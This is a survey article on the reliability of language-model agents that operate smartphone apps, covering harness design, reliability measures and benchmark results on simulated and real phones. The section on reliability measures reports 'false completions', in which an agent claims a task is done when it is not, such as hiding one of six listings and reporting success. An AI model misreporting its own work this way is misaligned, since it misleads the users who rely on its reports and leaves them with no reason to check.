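# Reliability of language-model assistants on smartphones: what they can automate and what stands in the way of dependable use

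## How a language model operates a phone, and what reliability means

A phone agent is a language-model system that carries out requests by operating apps on a phone. The user says or types a request such as "add milk to my grocery cart", and the agent opens the app, taps, types and scrolls until the milk is in the cart or the attempt fails. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, captures the screen, passes it to the model and executes the action the model returns. An agent can be able to do a task without being dependable at it. If it gets the milk right four times out of five, most people would still check the cart every time.

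Earlier voice assistants worked from a fixed list of commands. Siri arrived in 2011, and SiriKit, its later link to other companies' apps, covered only the kinds of request Apple had defined in advance, such as calls, messages, payments, workouts and notes. Programmers could also script a phone tap by tap, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* that such scripts break easily and are expensive to maintain. With language models, developers no longer need to foresee each request. The survey *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025) contrasts static scripts with agents, which plan their own steps from the instruction and the current screen. The drawback is that nobody has checked those steps beforehand.

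### The loop

Google's developer guide to Computer Use, a tool that lets its Gemini models operate browsers, desktops and phones, describes the basic cycle. A program called the harness sends the model the request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action. The harness executes the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. This takes little code. *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* does it on a simulated phone.

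In the milk example, the first screenshot shows the home screen, and the model returns an instruction to open the grocery app. The next shows the app's front page, and the model returns the coordinates of a tap with a short statement of purpose, such as "tap the search box". The coordinates run from 0 to about 1,000 in each direction whatever the size of the screen, so the harness has to convert them. On a display 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, a tap at (884, 190) lands about 955 pixels across and 365 down. The agent then types "milk", submits the search, picks a product from the results, presses the "+" beside it and opens the cart to check it. The whole task takes seven or eight actions if nothing goes wrong. Researchers call the full record of screens and actions in one attempt a trajectory.

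Operating a phone requires two separate skills, planning and grounding. Planning is working out the next step, such as pressing the "+" beside the whole milk. Grounding is finding the screen element or coordinates that match the intended press. A model can plan correctly but fail at grounding, for example by pressing the "+" beside the oat milk instead.

Then there is checking. A simple harness leaves this to the model's reading of the next screenshot. Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Coati*, describe an agent of that name, installed as an ordinary Android app, in which checking is a step of its own. They have a good reason for it: when Android reports that a tap went through, this means only that the system accepted the tap, and the app may still do nothing. Some list views ignored Coati's simulated taps, and one app dropped presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after launch. So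 the harness compares the screen before and after each action and sorts the result into one of five outcomes:

- the expected change happened, and the agent continues
- the action had no effect, and the agent replans
- the agent has strayed to a screen that does not fit the task, and it recovers or stops
- the screen changed in a way the model did not predict, and the model reasons again from what is there now
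- the evidence is too thin to tell, and the harness looks again without assuming success

When the agent adds the milk, the only sign that its tap worked may be the counter beside the "+" changing from 0 to 1. If the agent misses that change and taps again, it buys two cartons.

### Three routes into an app

The walk-through above used screenshots and simulated touches. An assistant can also reach an app through a connector or the accessibility tree, and the route it uses limits what it can find out and do.

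A connector is a programmed link through which an assistant calls an app's functions without using its screens. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the documentation for Android's version, happens to include nearly the milk case: a function called addItemsToShoppingList takes the names of the items and returns the final list. One call replaces the whole sequence of taps. There is no button to miss, and the returned list doubles as the check. (A shopping list is not yet a shop's cart, and a grocer would have to write a function for that.)

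A connector can do only what the developer has declared. If the grocer offers a function for adding items but none for choosing a delivery slot, the assistant cannot choose a slot. Apple's system is narrower. Apple's *App schema domains* lists the areas in which apps can offer actions to Siri and Apple Intelligence, including mail, calendar, messages, maps and reminders. The list is much longer than the old fixed one, but it does not include shopping, and developers cannot add new areas. In *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A*, an Apple engineer told the forum user svoest that only Apple defines these categories, and suggested App Shortcuts or a search function inside the app as fallbacks.

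Android provides screen readers and similar services with a structured text description of the elements on a screen, called the accessibility tree. It lists each element's type, text and position, and whether the element responds to a tap. Where the tree works, it is close to ideal for an agent because the text is exact and the harness can press an element without guessing its coordinates. The tree can also include elements that are hidden or further down the page.

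App developers have to supply much of this information, and often they don't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined a 2024 collection of Android screens and found no description on about 43% of the elements that needed one. For input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, the figure was about 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. These numbers somewhat overstate the problem because the tree does not distinguish decorative pictures from meaningful ones. Still, a "+" icon can easily appear in the tree as a tappable image with no name. Games, custom-drawn canvases and some embedded web pages may add nothing to the tree at all. An overlay can also remove elements from the tree. When Coati's progress overlay accepted touches, Android marked everything beneath it as invisible, and only 2 of 63 elements remained.

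Zhang and colleagues ran 75 everyday tasks on 25 Android apps, and in about a third of the runs the harness failed to retrieve the app's interface. They used GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are now old models, but a better model in the same harness would have had the same failures because the problem was in how the harness accessed the apps.

A screenshot shows what a person would see, including icons, photographs and anything drawn on a canvas, but not what lies below the edge of the screen. The model has to work out every position from pixels. Using screenshots also sends whatever is on display, including private messages, to the company running the model. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, adding screenshots to the text description raised the success rate by four to five percentage points and multiplied the cost of the model roughly 25 times, at mid-2025 prices. Seeing a button is also only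 useful if the harness can press it. On Reddit and Instagram, the agent failed even with screenshots because the harness still lacked interface elements it could act on.

Practical systems mix the routes. Ying and colleagues' system reads the tree first and has a model interpret the screenshot where the tree is empty. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) sets out Google's plan for Android, which pairs connectors with screen automation for tasks that no connector covers. Screen automation means operating an app through its visible interface.

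### Measures of reliability

The success rate is the share of attempts that end with the requested result. For a user, it is roughly the chance that the next request will work, provided the request resembles the tested ones. The rate depends on how success is judged and which attempts are counted. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 test tasks on a simulated phone, a program judges success by checking the state of the app afterwards, not by relying on the agent's report. Testers may exclude some environment errors, which are failures they attribute to the phone, network, account or app rather than the model. Ying and colleagues excluded and reran attempts in which the environment failed before the agent acted. This is fair when comparing agents, but the resulting success rate omits failures that users would experience.

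All-run success is the share of tasks that an agent completes in every one of several repeated attempts. It is the relevant measure for someone who wants to hand over a recurring task such as the weekly shop. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop computer tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of the tasks the same agent with the same instruction succeeded in some runs and failed in others. These results are not directly comparable with Coati's on AndroidWorld, which look much steadier, with an average success rate of 86.5% and 81.9% of tasks solved in all three trials. All-run success cannot rise as more runs are added, so an agent tested three times will tend to look more reliable than one tested ten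 times.

Even an agent that is perfectly consistent on the tester's phone may fail on someone else's, because past orders, saved lists and recommendations change what the screen shows. All-user success measures the share of tasks that an agent completes for every user whose app contents the testers tried. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, tested six small open models and found success rates between 47.5% and 53.7%, but all-user success between 16.7% and 25.8%. Some of that gap probably reflects ordinary variation from run to run, but the lower figures are still the better guide to whether an agent that does well in a demonstration will do well on a user's own phone.

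A false completion is a report by the agent that a task is done when it is not. This is often worse than an open failure, because the user has no reason to check and finds out only later. The usual measure is the share of "done" reports that are wrong. In the AndroidWorld comparison by Ying and colleagues, this share ranged from 5.4% for Coati to 14.5% for the worst agent with a reported figure. In one of their own failures, the agent was supposed to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. It hid one of six and reported success. A check of the final screen accepted the report because the other five listings were below the edge of the screen.

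Finally, a takeover is a pause in which the agent hands a step, such as payment or login, to the user. This limits the damage an error can do, but the agent saves less work because someone has to be there. In a lighter version, the agent only asks for approval. Gemini's screen automation, for instance, is designed to alert the user before a purchase. Takeovers also make success rates harder to measure. If a run stops at the payment screen as designed, counting it as a failure penalises caution, but counting it as a success hides that the user had to finish the job.

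### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task needs N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. The results fall faster than most people expect:

| Correct per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
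| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

AndroidWorld tasks take about thirteen steps on average, which at 98% per step would mean success about 77% of the time. The formula can also be solved for task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest task an agent can complete with probability s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. If a user wants 90% reliability, an agent at 98% per step can complete about 5 steps and an agent at 99.5% about 21. An improvement of 1.5 percentage points per step therefore roughly quadruples the length of task the user can hand over.

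An agent becomes more reliable when the model makes fewer mistakes or when the agent catches them. Suppose the model errs on 2% of steps, but the agent notices and repairs three quarters of those errors before they do harm. Uncorrected errors then fall to 0.5% of steps, and a 20-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 67%, even though the model's first choices are no better. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using a slightly more detailed mathematical model. In their model, a sound run has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. A 25% chance of recovery at each step raises the share of runs that avoid permanent failure for 100 steps from about a tenth to about six tenths. These parameters are made up to show how much recovery matters.

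Checkers have mixed results in practice. Over three AndroidWorld trials, Coati's checker rejected 61 reports of completion. The agent then solved 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. However, the success rate was 89.7% both in a single trial without the checker and in the matching trial with it. False completions fell from 8.0% of "done" reports (9 of 112) to 5.4% (16 of 299), but the counts are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A checker can also reject good work. In one run, the agent changed the app correctly, but the checker rejected its work three times because no single screen showed all six items. Some errors also cannot be undone, such as an order already placed or a message already sent.

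The formula p^N depends on errors being independent, meaning that a mistake at step 4 does not change the chance of a mistake at step 5. This is only approximately true. Sinha and colleagues tested it by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns on a simple running-sum task. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on later turns, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Wang and colleagues cite an older programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that difference may be because failed edits occur on harder tasks.

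Making a task longer seems to lower accuracy on individual steps. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared shorter and longer versions of the same problem, scoring only the opening steps that both shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. The task was synthetic and did not involve phones, but if the result holds for phone tasks, per-step accuracy measured on short errands will overestimate accuracy on long ones.

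Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which the risk of failure is constant per unit of task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success (67% becomes about 45%). Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data cannot establish whether it does. If tasks vary in difficulty but each has its own constant risk, the hard ones tend to fail early and those still running are increasingly the easy ones, so the measured risk falls even though the risk for each task stays the same.

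Repeated attempts show that tasks do differ in this way. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Coati's results show the same pattern. With an average success rate of 86.5%, three independent trials would all succeed on about 65% of tasks, but the actual figure was 81.9%. Failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so an agent that has just failed at an errand is unlikely to succeed on the next try, even if its average is high.

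## Benchmarks on simulated phones

Most published success rates for phone agents come from emulators, which are programs that run a phone's whole operating system on an ordinary computer. A harness can operate an emulator as it would a real phone. Researchers can reset the emulator to the same state before every attempt and inspect its files afterwards, which they can rarely do with a commercial app on a real phone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

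### How a program checks the result

In *AndroidWorld* (2024), Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues describe the benchmark that most later ones build on or compare themselves with. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps. One of them, adding an event to a calendar app, runs like this:

1. The benchmark software prepares an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and fixed versions of the apps. It sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 and puts the calendar's data into a known starting state.
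2. It fills in a template with random details. The agent receives a request to create an event on a certain date and hour, with a certain title, description and length.
3. The agent works from screenshots and the accessibility tree until it stops or reaches a step limit, typically twice the number of steps a person needed.
4. A checking program opens the calendar's database and looks for an event with exactly those details. If it finds one, the attempt succeeds.

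The checking program uses the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that can read files, databases and settings. For a text message it searches the message database, and for a drawing it looks for the saved file. A few tasks, such as those involving a timer, leave no data that is easy to inspect, so the program reads the screen instead. If a task has two parts, such as writing a note and texting it to someone, each part earns half the credit.

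Many earlier tests compared each action with a recorded human demonstration and penalised agents for taking a different but valid path. If a test checks the final state instead, an agent can pass by any path that completes the task, and it fails if it reports success without completing it.

The check covers only what its author thought to test. A program that looks for the new event will pass an agent that also deleted an old one, unless it also tests for unwanted changes. It will also pass an agent that added the event without using the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks through a command line, without using the phone's screen. That is a valid result for the benchmark, but an assistant installed like an ordinary app would not normally have command-line access.

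### AndroidWorld scores, from 31% to above 90%

The best agent in the original tests used GPT-4 Turbo and completed 30.6% of the tasks, while human testers completed 80.0%. By December 2025 the leading entries on the public leaderboard had passed 90%, and Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *MobileWorld* that the benchmark could no longer separate good agents from better ones. Those entries also outscored the human testers, who probably failed tasks such as calendar entries and text messages more because of slips and strict checks than because the tasks were difficult.

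Scores above 90% come from particular combinations of model and harness. The agent FinalRun, for example, has a published score of 97.4%. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it with Gemini Flash 3.0 on 104 of the tasks, and it completed 68.3%. Ying and colleagues got 59.9% in their comparison. FinalRun did not reproduce its published score in these setups, but that score may still be correct, because the underlying models may have differed. General models have also scored lower than the leaderboard's best entries. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) lists 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

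Scores also depend on the random details in the tasks. Rawles and colleagues ran one agent with three different sets of names, dates and amounts, and it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. On some tasks it failed every time with one set of details and succeeded fairly often with others. A lead of two or three points on a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

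*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld does not systematically vary the visual theme or the data already in the apps. The larger problem is that its tasks are easy. Fewer than one in ten involve more than one app, and none involve shopping or workplace chat.

### Harder successors

Shops and messaging services keep their data on company servers, which a checking program cannot read. Kong and colleagues therefore ran their own servers with open-source substitutes, such as Mattermost for Slack and Mastodon for X. Their benchmark, MobileWorld, has 201 tasks, and 62% of them span several apps. An agent using GPT-5 took an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. Before accepting a task, annotators had to complete it themselves and pass the program's check, which guards against impossible tasks.

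Some MobileWorld tasks require the agent to question the user or call outside tools. Most published comparisons use only the rest, which the agent completes entirely through the screen. There were 116 of these in the original paper and 117 in later reports. The best score on them in December 2025 was 55.6%. In July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gave these results with a limit of 50 steps:

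| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | 82.1% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% |

Alibaba trained Qwen-UI-Agent specifically to operate interfaces, while the other four are general models. Alibaba researchers also created MobileWorld. That gave the company more opportunity than its rivals to train on similar apps and tasks, intentionally or not, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

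Doubling the step limit to 100 raised Qwen-UI-Agent's success rate from 82.1% to 85.5%, or about four more tasks out of 117. Some 17 tasks still failed, so running out of steps was not the main problem.

These figures don't cover the latest models. *Trace2World* (October 2026) has a later comparison that adds UI-Venus-2-27B at 76.1% and Kimi K3 at 74.4%, but it has no results for the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost eight points higher than GPT-5.5 in that comparison, so the newest general models may well score above 70%.

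*Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 300 tasks into four tiers to test whether a high average score means that an agent can handle a complicated errand. The benchmark, GMA, includes seven apps adapted from open-source projects for services such as food delivery, shopping and travel. Atomic tasks need one operation, compositional tasks chain several (usually in one app), cross-application tasks carry information between apps, and realistic tasks draw on four to seven apps. In one realistic task, the agent works out from a chat poll what kind of product the group wants, finds the budget in an email, compares products in a shop and adds the delivery to the calendar.

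The agents saw only screenshots and had up to 150 steps. These are the four models with the highest overall scores, out of eight tested:

| Tier | Tasks | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | Seed 2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 73 | 93% | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| Compositional | 129 | 71% | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| Cross-application | 78 | 53% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| Realistic | 20 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
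| All | 300 | 67% | 63% | 62% | 60% |

The realistic tier is too small to rank the models, since a score of 10% means two completed tasks and 20% means four. But all four models scored 69 to 83 percentage points lower on it than on the atomic tier. Partial progress was much more common than success. Claude Opus 4.7 completed about 45% of the parts of the realistic tasks but only 15% of the tasks in full. A partly completed task may be no better for a user than a failure, for example if the assistant finds the right product but books the delivery for the wrong day.

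To get closer to everyday use, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AppSim-Bench*, had a coding agent write imitations of 17 commercial apps, including WhatsApp, Amazon, Uber Eats and WeChat. People then tested and corrected them. Annotators comparing real and imitation screenshots could not tell which was real in 46% of cases, but when they did choose, they were right 81% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate across 557 tasks, 50.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all within one percentage point. Many of the tasks are short, but even on those that took a person at most five steps, the leading model failed about 40% of the time.

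*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bases its 149 tasks on what users might ask for instead of what each app can do. They include vague requests, instructions that conflict with what is on the phone, drawing on an image and reacting to a screen that keeps changing. The best agent, which combined Gemini 3 Pro with a separate model for grounding, completed 36.9%. Its models are now about a year old, so the score is a poor guide to what current agents can do, and the pattern of failures is more useful.

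### Why the agents fail

Forgetting is the best-supported cause, because Zhu and colleagues tested it by changing the harness while keeping the model the same. Harnesses usually discard old screenshots to reduce cost, and the agent may lose what it read on them. Qwen3.7-Plus completed 43.3% of GMA with only the latest screenshot and 52.0% with the last eight. Keeping sixteen brought no further gain. Adding a running record of requirements and progress raised the one-screenshot score to 53.7%.

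Replacing discarded screenshots with short written captions helped most on the hardest tier, where the share of realistic subtasks completed rose from 11% to 35%. Some apparent model failures therefore come from the harness, and developers can fix these without waiting for a better model.

Gong and colleagues also name memory as the main bottleneck, together with perception, the ability to read the screen. They labelled each task with the abilities it requires and found lower success where the demands were higher. Their evidence is weaker because tasks that need a lot of memory also tend to be long, so the lower success may be due to length instead. The lowest success rates, which are more informative, were 2.5% on tasks that required watching a changing screen and 4.2% on tasks such as drawing a letter or circling an object in a photo, averaged over nine agents. An agent that takes one screenshot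 per step can easily miss changes between screenshots.

Reading ordinary text and numbers seems to be much less of a problem. Feng and colleagues audited 1,287 steps from numerical tasks in one of their apps and found one error of perception or extraction. The agents reasoned badly about numbers they had read correctly. Applying a cutoff while searching, such as considering only items below a certain price, was the hardest numerical skill, and the best model managed it 43% of the time. These findings fit those from VenusBench-Mobile if perception fails mainly on moving or graphical content, but an audit of one app cannot establish that.

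Success rates also fall as tasks get longer. On AppSim-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 59% of tasks that take a person up to five steps, 54% of those that take six to ten, and 28% of longer ones. Compounding errors would produce roughly this pattern, though longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways.

Many failed runs end in repetition. Across the 19 agents that Feng and colleagues tested, 2,036 runs used up all 50 steps, and fewer than 1% of those succeeded. In 83% of these 2,036 runs, the agent took the same action at least three times in a row. Repetition can be legitimate, such as when scrolling down a long list, but runs like these help explain why raising the step limit helped Qwen-UI-Agent so little.

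On AppSim-Bench, 28.6% of the tasks were not solved by any of the 19 agents, so switching between these agents would not help a user with those tasks. Success also depends heavily on the app, which makes an overall score a poor guide to how well an agent will work in a particular one. The leading models completed about 60% of tasks in the Chinese apps and 40% in the English ones, and on GMA the agents completed an average of only 20% of the required parts of tasks involving the travel app.

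Small changes to the setup can make an agent fail. Gong and colleagues tested 20 tasks in their original form, then repeated each with a Chinese instruction, a reworded instruction, a dark theme and a tablet screen. Their best agent scored between 25% and 35% under each of the five conditions but completed only three of the 20 tasks under all five.

### Simulated iPhones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Android. An exception is *iOSWorld* (2026), which Jang, Woodside and colleagues built to run on Apple's iPhone simulator. They wrote 26 apps and filled them with the connected records of one fictional person, Jordan Avery. For example, a food order in one app appears as a charge in the banking app and a receipt in the mail app. The 133 tasks include requests that depend on this history, such as finding Avery's usual commute and ordering a ride along it.

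The five leading models completed between 20% and 29% of tasks from screenshots alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26%, which rose to 52% when it also had the accessibility tree and commands for opening apps directly. On tasks that depended on personal history, its score rose from 9% to 54%. The commands seem to have mattered at least as much as the tree. In about 70% of the tasks that Opus passed only with the extra access, its screenshot-only attempt had run into problems on the home screen or while switching apps.

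That extra access comes from a developer tool that needs a connected Mac, so an assistant on someone's iPhone would not have it. Jang and colleagues therefore treat the screenshot scores as realistic and the higher scores as an upper bound.

Two features of the test make its results less reliable than those from AndroidWorld. First, a language model judged success by reviewing each trajectory. It agreed with human reviewers on 89% of the 128 runs they checked, but the 11% disagreement is larger than the gap between the two best models. Second, the limit of 50 steps mattered more than on MobileWorld. With the extra access, about half of the leading models' failures came from runs that reached the limit, and the Opus score on personal-history tasks was only 17% after 30 steps. A higher limit might have raised the results noticeably.

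The tested models are also several releases old. *iPrefBench* (2026), a second iPhone benchmark, uses the same simulated apps and adds a simulated user the agent can question.

### What simulation leaves out and what it does best

Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. Later benchmarks added accounts and servers, but these change only when the researchers change them. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists obstacles that agents meet on real phones but rarely in simulations: pop-ups, expired logins, permission requests and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that services use to block automated visitors). Feng and colleagues add advertisements, personalised recommendations, slow networks, pages that fail to load and the clutter that builds up over years of use.

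Gong and colleagues simulated incoming calls, app crashes and unrelated pop-ups while their agents worked. The best agent still completed 75% of the interrupted tasks, its highest score in any category. But these tasks were adapted from AndroidWorld and were fairly easy. A scripted phone call is also much easier to handle than an expired login or a check designed to keep programs out.

These omissions remove many causes of failure, which can make simulated scores too optimistic, but benchmark designers also deliberately choose hard tasks, since easy ones no longer distinguish between agents. A benchmark score therefore predicts a particular user's results only if the mix of tasks is similar. Someone who mostly wants to set alarms and send messages may see better results than the GMA average, and someone who wants to plan a group trip may see much worse.

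Simulation is most useful for comparing agents and finding out why they fail. Every agent starts from the same state, so differences in the results come from the agents or from chance, rather than from an advertisement that appeared in one run. When a program judges whether the agent succeeded, it checks actual data. Agents can send messages, place orders and delete files without harming anyone, so researchers can run the same task hundreds of times. An experiment that changes only one part of the harness, like the one on screenshot history, would be very hard to run cleanly with live apps.

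Lim and colleagues located the first error in recorded AndroidWorld attempts, restored the emulator to the moment just before or just after it, and let another agent continue. In 65 such cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the task 36 times when it started before the error and 31 times when it started after. The difference is small, and the 29 failures from before the error suggest that these tasks were hard for it anyway. The harness had a larger effect. In the full set of 80 cases, Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered from the error 27.5% of the time with a basic harness and 67.5% with MobileRun, which reassesses the situation and replans.

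These benchmarks don't establish how an agent will do in a live commercial app. *HyMobileAgent* reports that its agent completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld but only 42.0% of a separate set of tasks on physical phones. Because the tasks differed, the gap reflects both the use of real phones and the harder requests.

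## Benchmarks on real phones with commercial apps

Testing agents in commercial apps on real phones shows how well they handle the apps people use. But researchers lose the exact checks and clean resets of simulation, and an agent can place a real order by mistake.

Most of the recent evidence comes from two Android benchmarks. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps. Many of the team work at StepFun, a Chinese AI company. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* introduces MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 tasks in 104 apps. In July 2026, Alibaba's own agent completed 97.5% of the tasks in AndroidDaily and 92.2% of those in MobileWorld-Real. A user would probably see a lower success rate, mainly because of what the tests count and leave out.

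### Choosing the tasks

Sui and colleagues gave the most tasks to the most heavily used apps, based on download rankings and active-user figures. The video editor CapCut has 31 tasks, and the social apps Rednote and Douyin and the photo editor Meitu have 30 each. Requests range from exact, such as ordering a luxury car from one address to another, to vague, such as "play something funny". In about half the tasks, the agent has to find or compare information. The rest involve creating content, sending messages, or actions such as booking and changing settings. Nearly two thirds of the tasks have three or more conditions.

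For MobileWorld-Real, people wrote tasks based on their own everyday needs, from shopping and finance to system settings. Alibaba's team labelled nearly half of them hard. In one task, the agent looks up an address in a map app, finds the most popular café within a kilometre in a review app, and reads three Rednote posts to see which coffee people recommend there. Qwen-UI-Agent needed 27 steps for this task.

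MobileWorld-Real covers the Chinese app market, and the most-tested apps in AndroidDaily also come from Chinese companies, so the results may not carry over to apps such as Uber or WhatsApp. In AppSim-Bench, which uses imitation apps, the leading models did much better in Chinese apps than in English ones.

### Grading a run from its screenshots

Because the apps don't expose their internal state, both teams use language models that can read images to grade each trajectory.

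Sui and colleagues' grader, GRADE, uses a written guideline for each task that lists what the agent must do, how good any output must be and what the agent must not do. For the grocery errand, a guideline might require one carton of the right milk in the cart, a correct price if the agent reports one, and no payment. GRADE goes through the trajectory step by step and records relevant evidence, such as a price that appeared on only one screen. It then compares this evidence with the guideline. GRADE can fail a run because of an obstacle the agent never got past, even if everything else looks complete.

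The team compared GRADE's verdicts with carefully reviewed human labels for 879 runs. They matched on 87.4% of the runs, but 86 of the 274 runs that GRADE passed had actually failed, while it failed only 25 that had succeeded. As a result, the success rate in this sample was 31% by GRADE's verdicts and 24% by the human labels. Most of the wrong passes came from missing a small visual detail, such as a wrong item or an ignored condition. People miss these details too. When five non-experts used the guidelines to grade 100 particularly ambiguous runs, each agreed with the reference labels on only 56% to 67% of them, compared with 73% for GRADE.

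Alibaba's grader, AutoJudge, gives the instruction, every action and every screenshot to five separate model judges. Each judge labels the run a pass, an agent failure or an environment error, and the majority decides. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 92.8% of 666 runs.

This doesn't necessarily make AutoJudge the better grader, because the samples were different. A grader that marked every run as a failure would have scored 76% on GRADE's sample, where most runs failed, and one that marked every run as a success would have scored about 71% on AutoJudge's, where most succeeded.

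AutoJudge's mistakes also nearly cancelled out. Leaving aside environment errors, the success rate was 73.8% by its verdicts and 73.9% by the experts'. It passed 17 of the 166 runs the experts judged to be agent failures, and failed 15 of the 471 they judged to be successes. When an agent rarely fails, the judge has few failures to pass by mistake and many successes it could wrongly fail, so if the same error rates applied to Qwen-UI-Agent, its 92.2% would be slightly too low.

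A judge's error rates on one agent may not apply to another, since one agent's mistakes can be harder for the judge to spot. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for another real-phone benchmark, with people settling the cases where the graders disagree.

### The July 2026 results

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives these success rates, among others:

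| Model | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 32.4% | 60.9% |

On MobileWorld-Real, Qwen-UI-Agent leads Seed 2.1 Pro by about 14 of 409 tasks, and the four leading general models are within about 16 tasks of one another. Differences this small could come from chance or from the grading, but the gap between these models and Kimi K2.6 is far too large to explain that way.

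GPT-5.6 Sol completed 70.1% of the simulated MobileWorld tasks and did about 15 percentage points better on MobileWorld-Real, which uses real phones. The simulated tasks are probably harder, and that seems to matter more than the obstacles a real phone adds.

### AndroidDaily's first scores

AndroidDaily (Sui et al., May 2026) tested twelve models. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 62.0% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 58.6% and Seed 2.0 Pro 45.4%. Models from StepFun, the company that created the benchmark, completed less than 30%, which suggests it was not designed to favor them.

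Scores fell as tasks became more complicated. Gemini 3 Pro completed 63.0% of tasks in a single app but 41.9% of those that needed several. The model was also slow, averaging 30 seconds per step, and long tasks often ran past the 40-minute limit. Slow models sometimes tapped the wrong item because the screen changed before they acted. In one run, the agent chose the right cinema from a list, but an AI-generated answer appeared above the list and pushed it down, so the tap landed on something else. This error would not have happened in a simulated app whose screen stays still between screenshots.

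Two months later, four general models scored above 92% in Alibaba's tests. Newer models explain part of the rise, and scores can jump sharply between releases. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60% on RealMobile, Xiaomi's real-phone benchmark.

But newer models are unlikely to explain all of it. Seed 2.1 Pro scored ten percentage points higher than Seed 2.0 Pro on the simulated MobileWorld, but almost fifty points higher on AndroidDaily. Scores also rose within an older model family, from 21.6% in May for the "Think" version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B to 60.9% in July for the "Instruct" version. These are different variants, but a 39-point gap between them would be surprising under the same test conditions.

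The grading is one possible cause. Alibaba's team used AutoJudge for its real-phone experiments, apparently including AndroidDaily. AutoJudge sets environment errors aside, while GRADE can count an unresolved obstacle as a failure. GRADE's written guidelines may also have been stricter than AutoJudge's criteria, but its mistakes can't account for the low scores in May, because it tended to pass too many runs by weak agents. Different time limits, different harnesses or help from a simulated user could also have raised the July scores.

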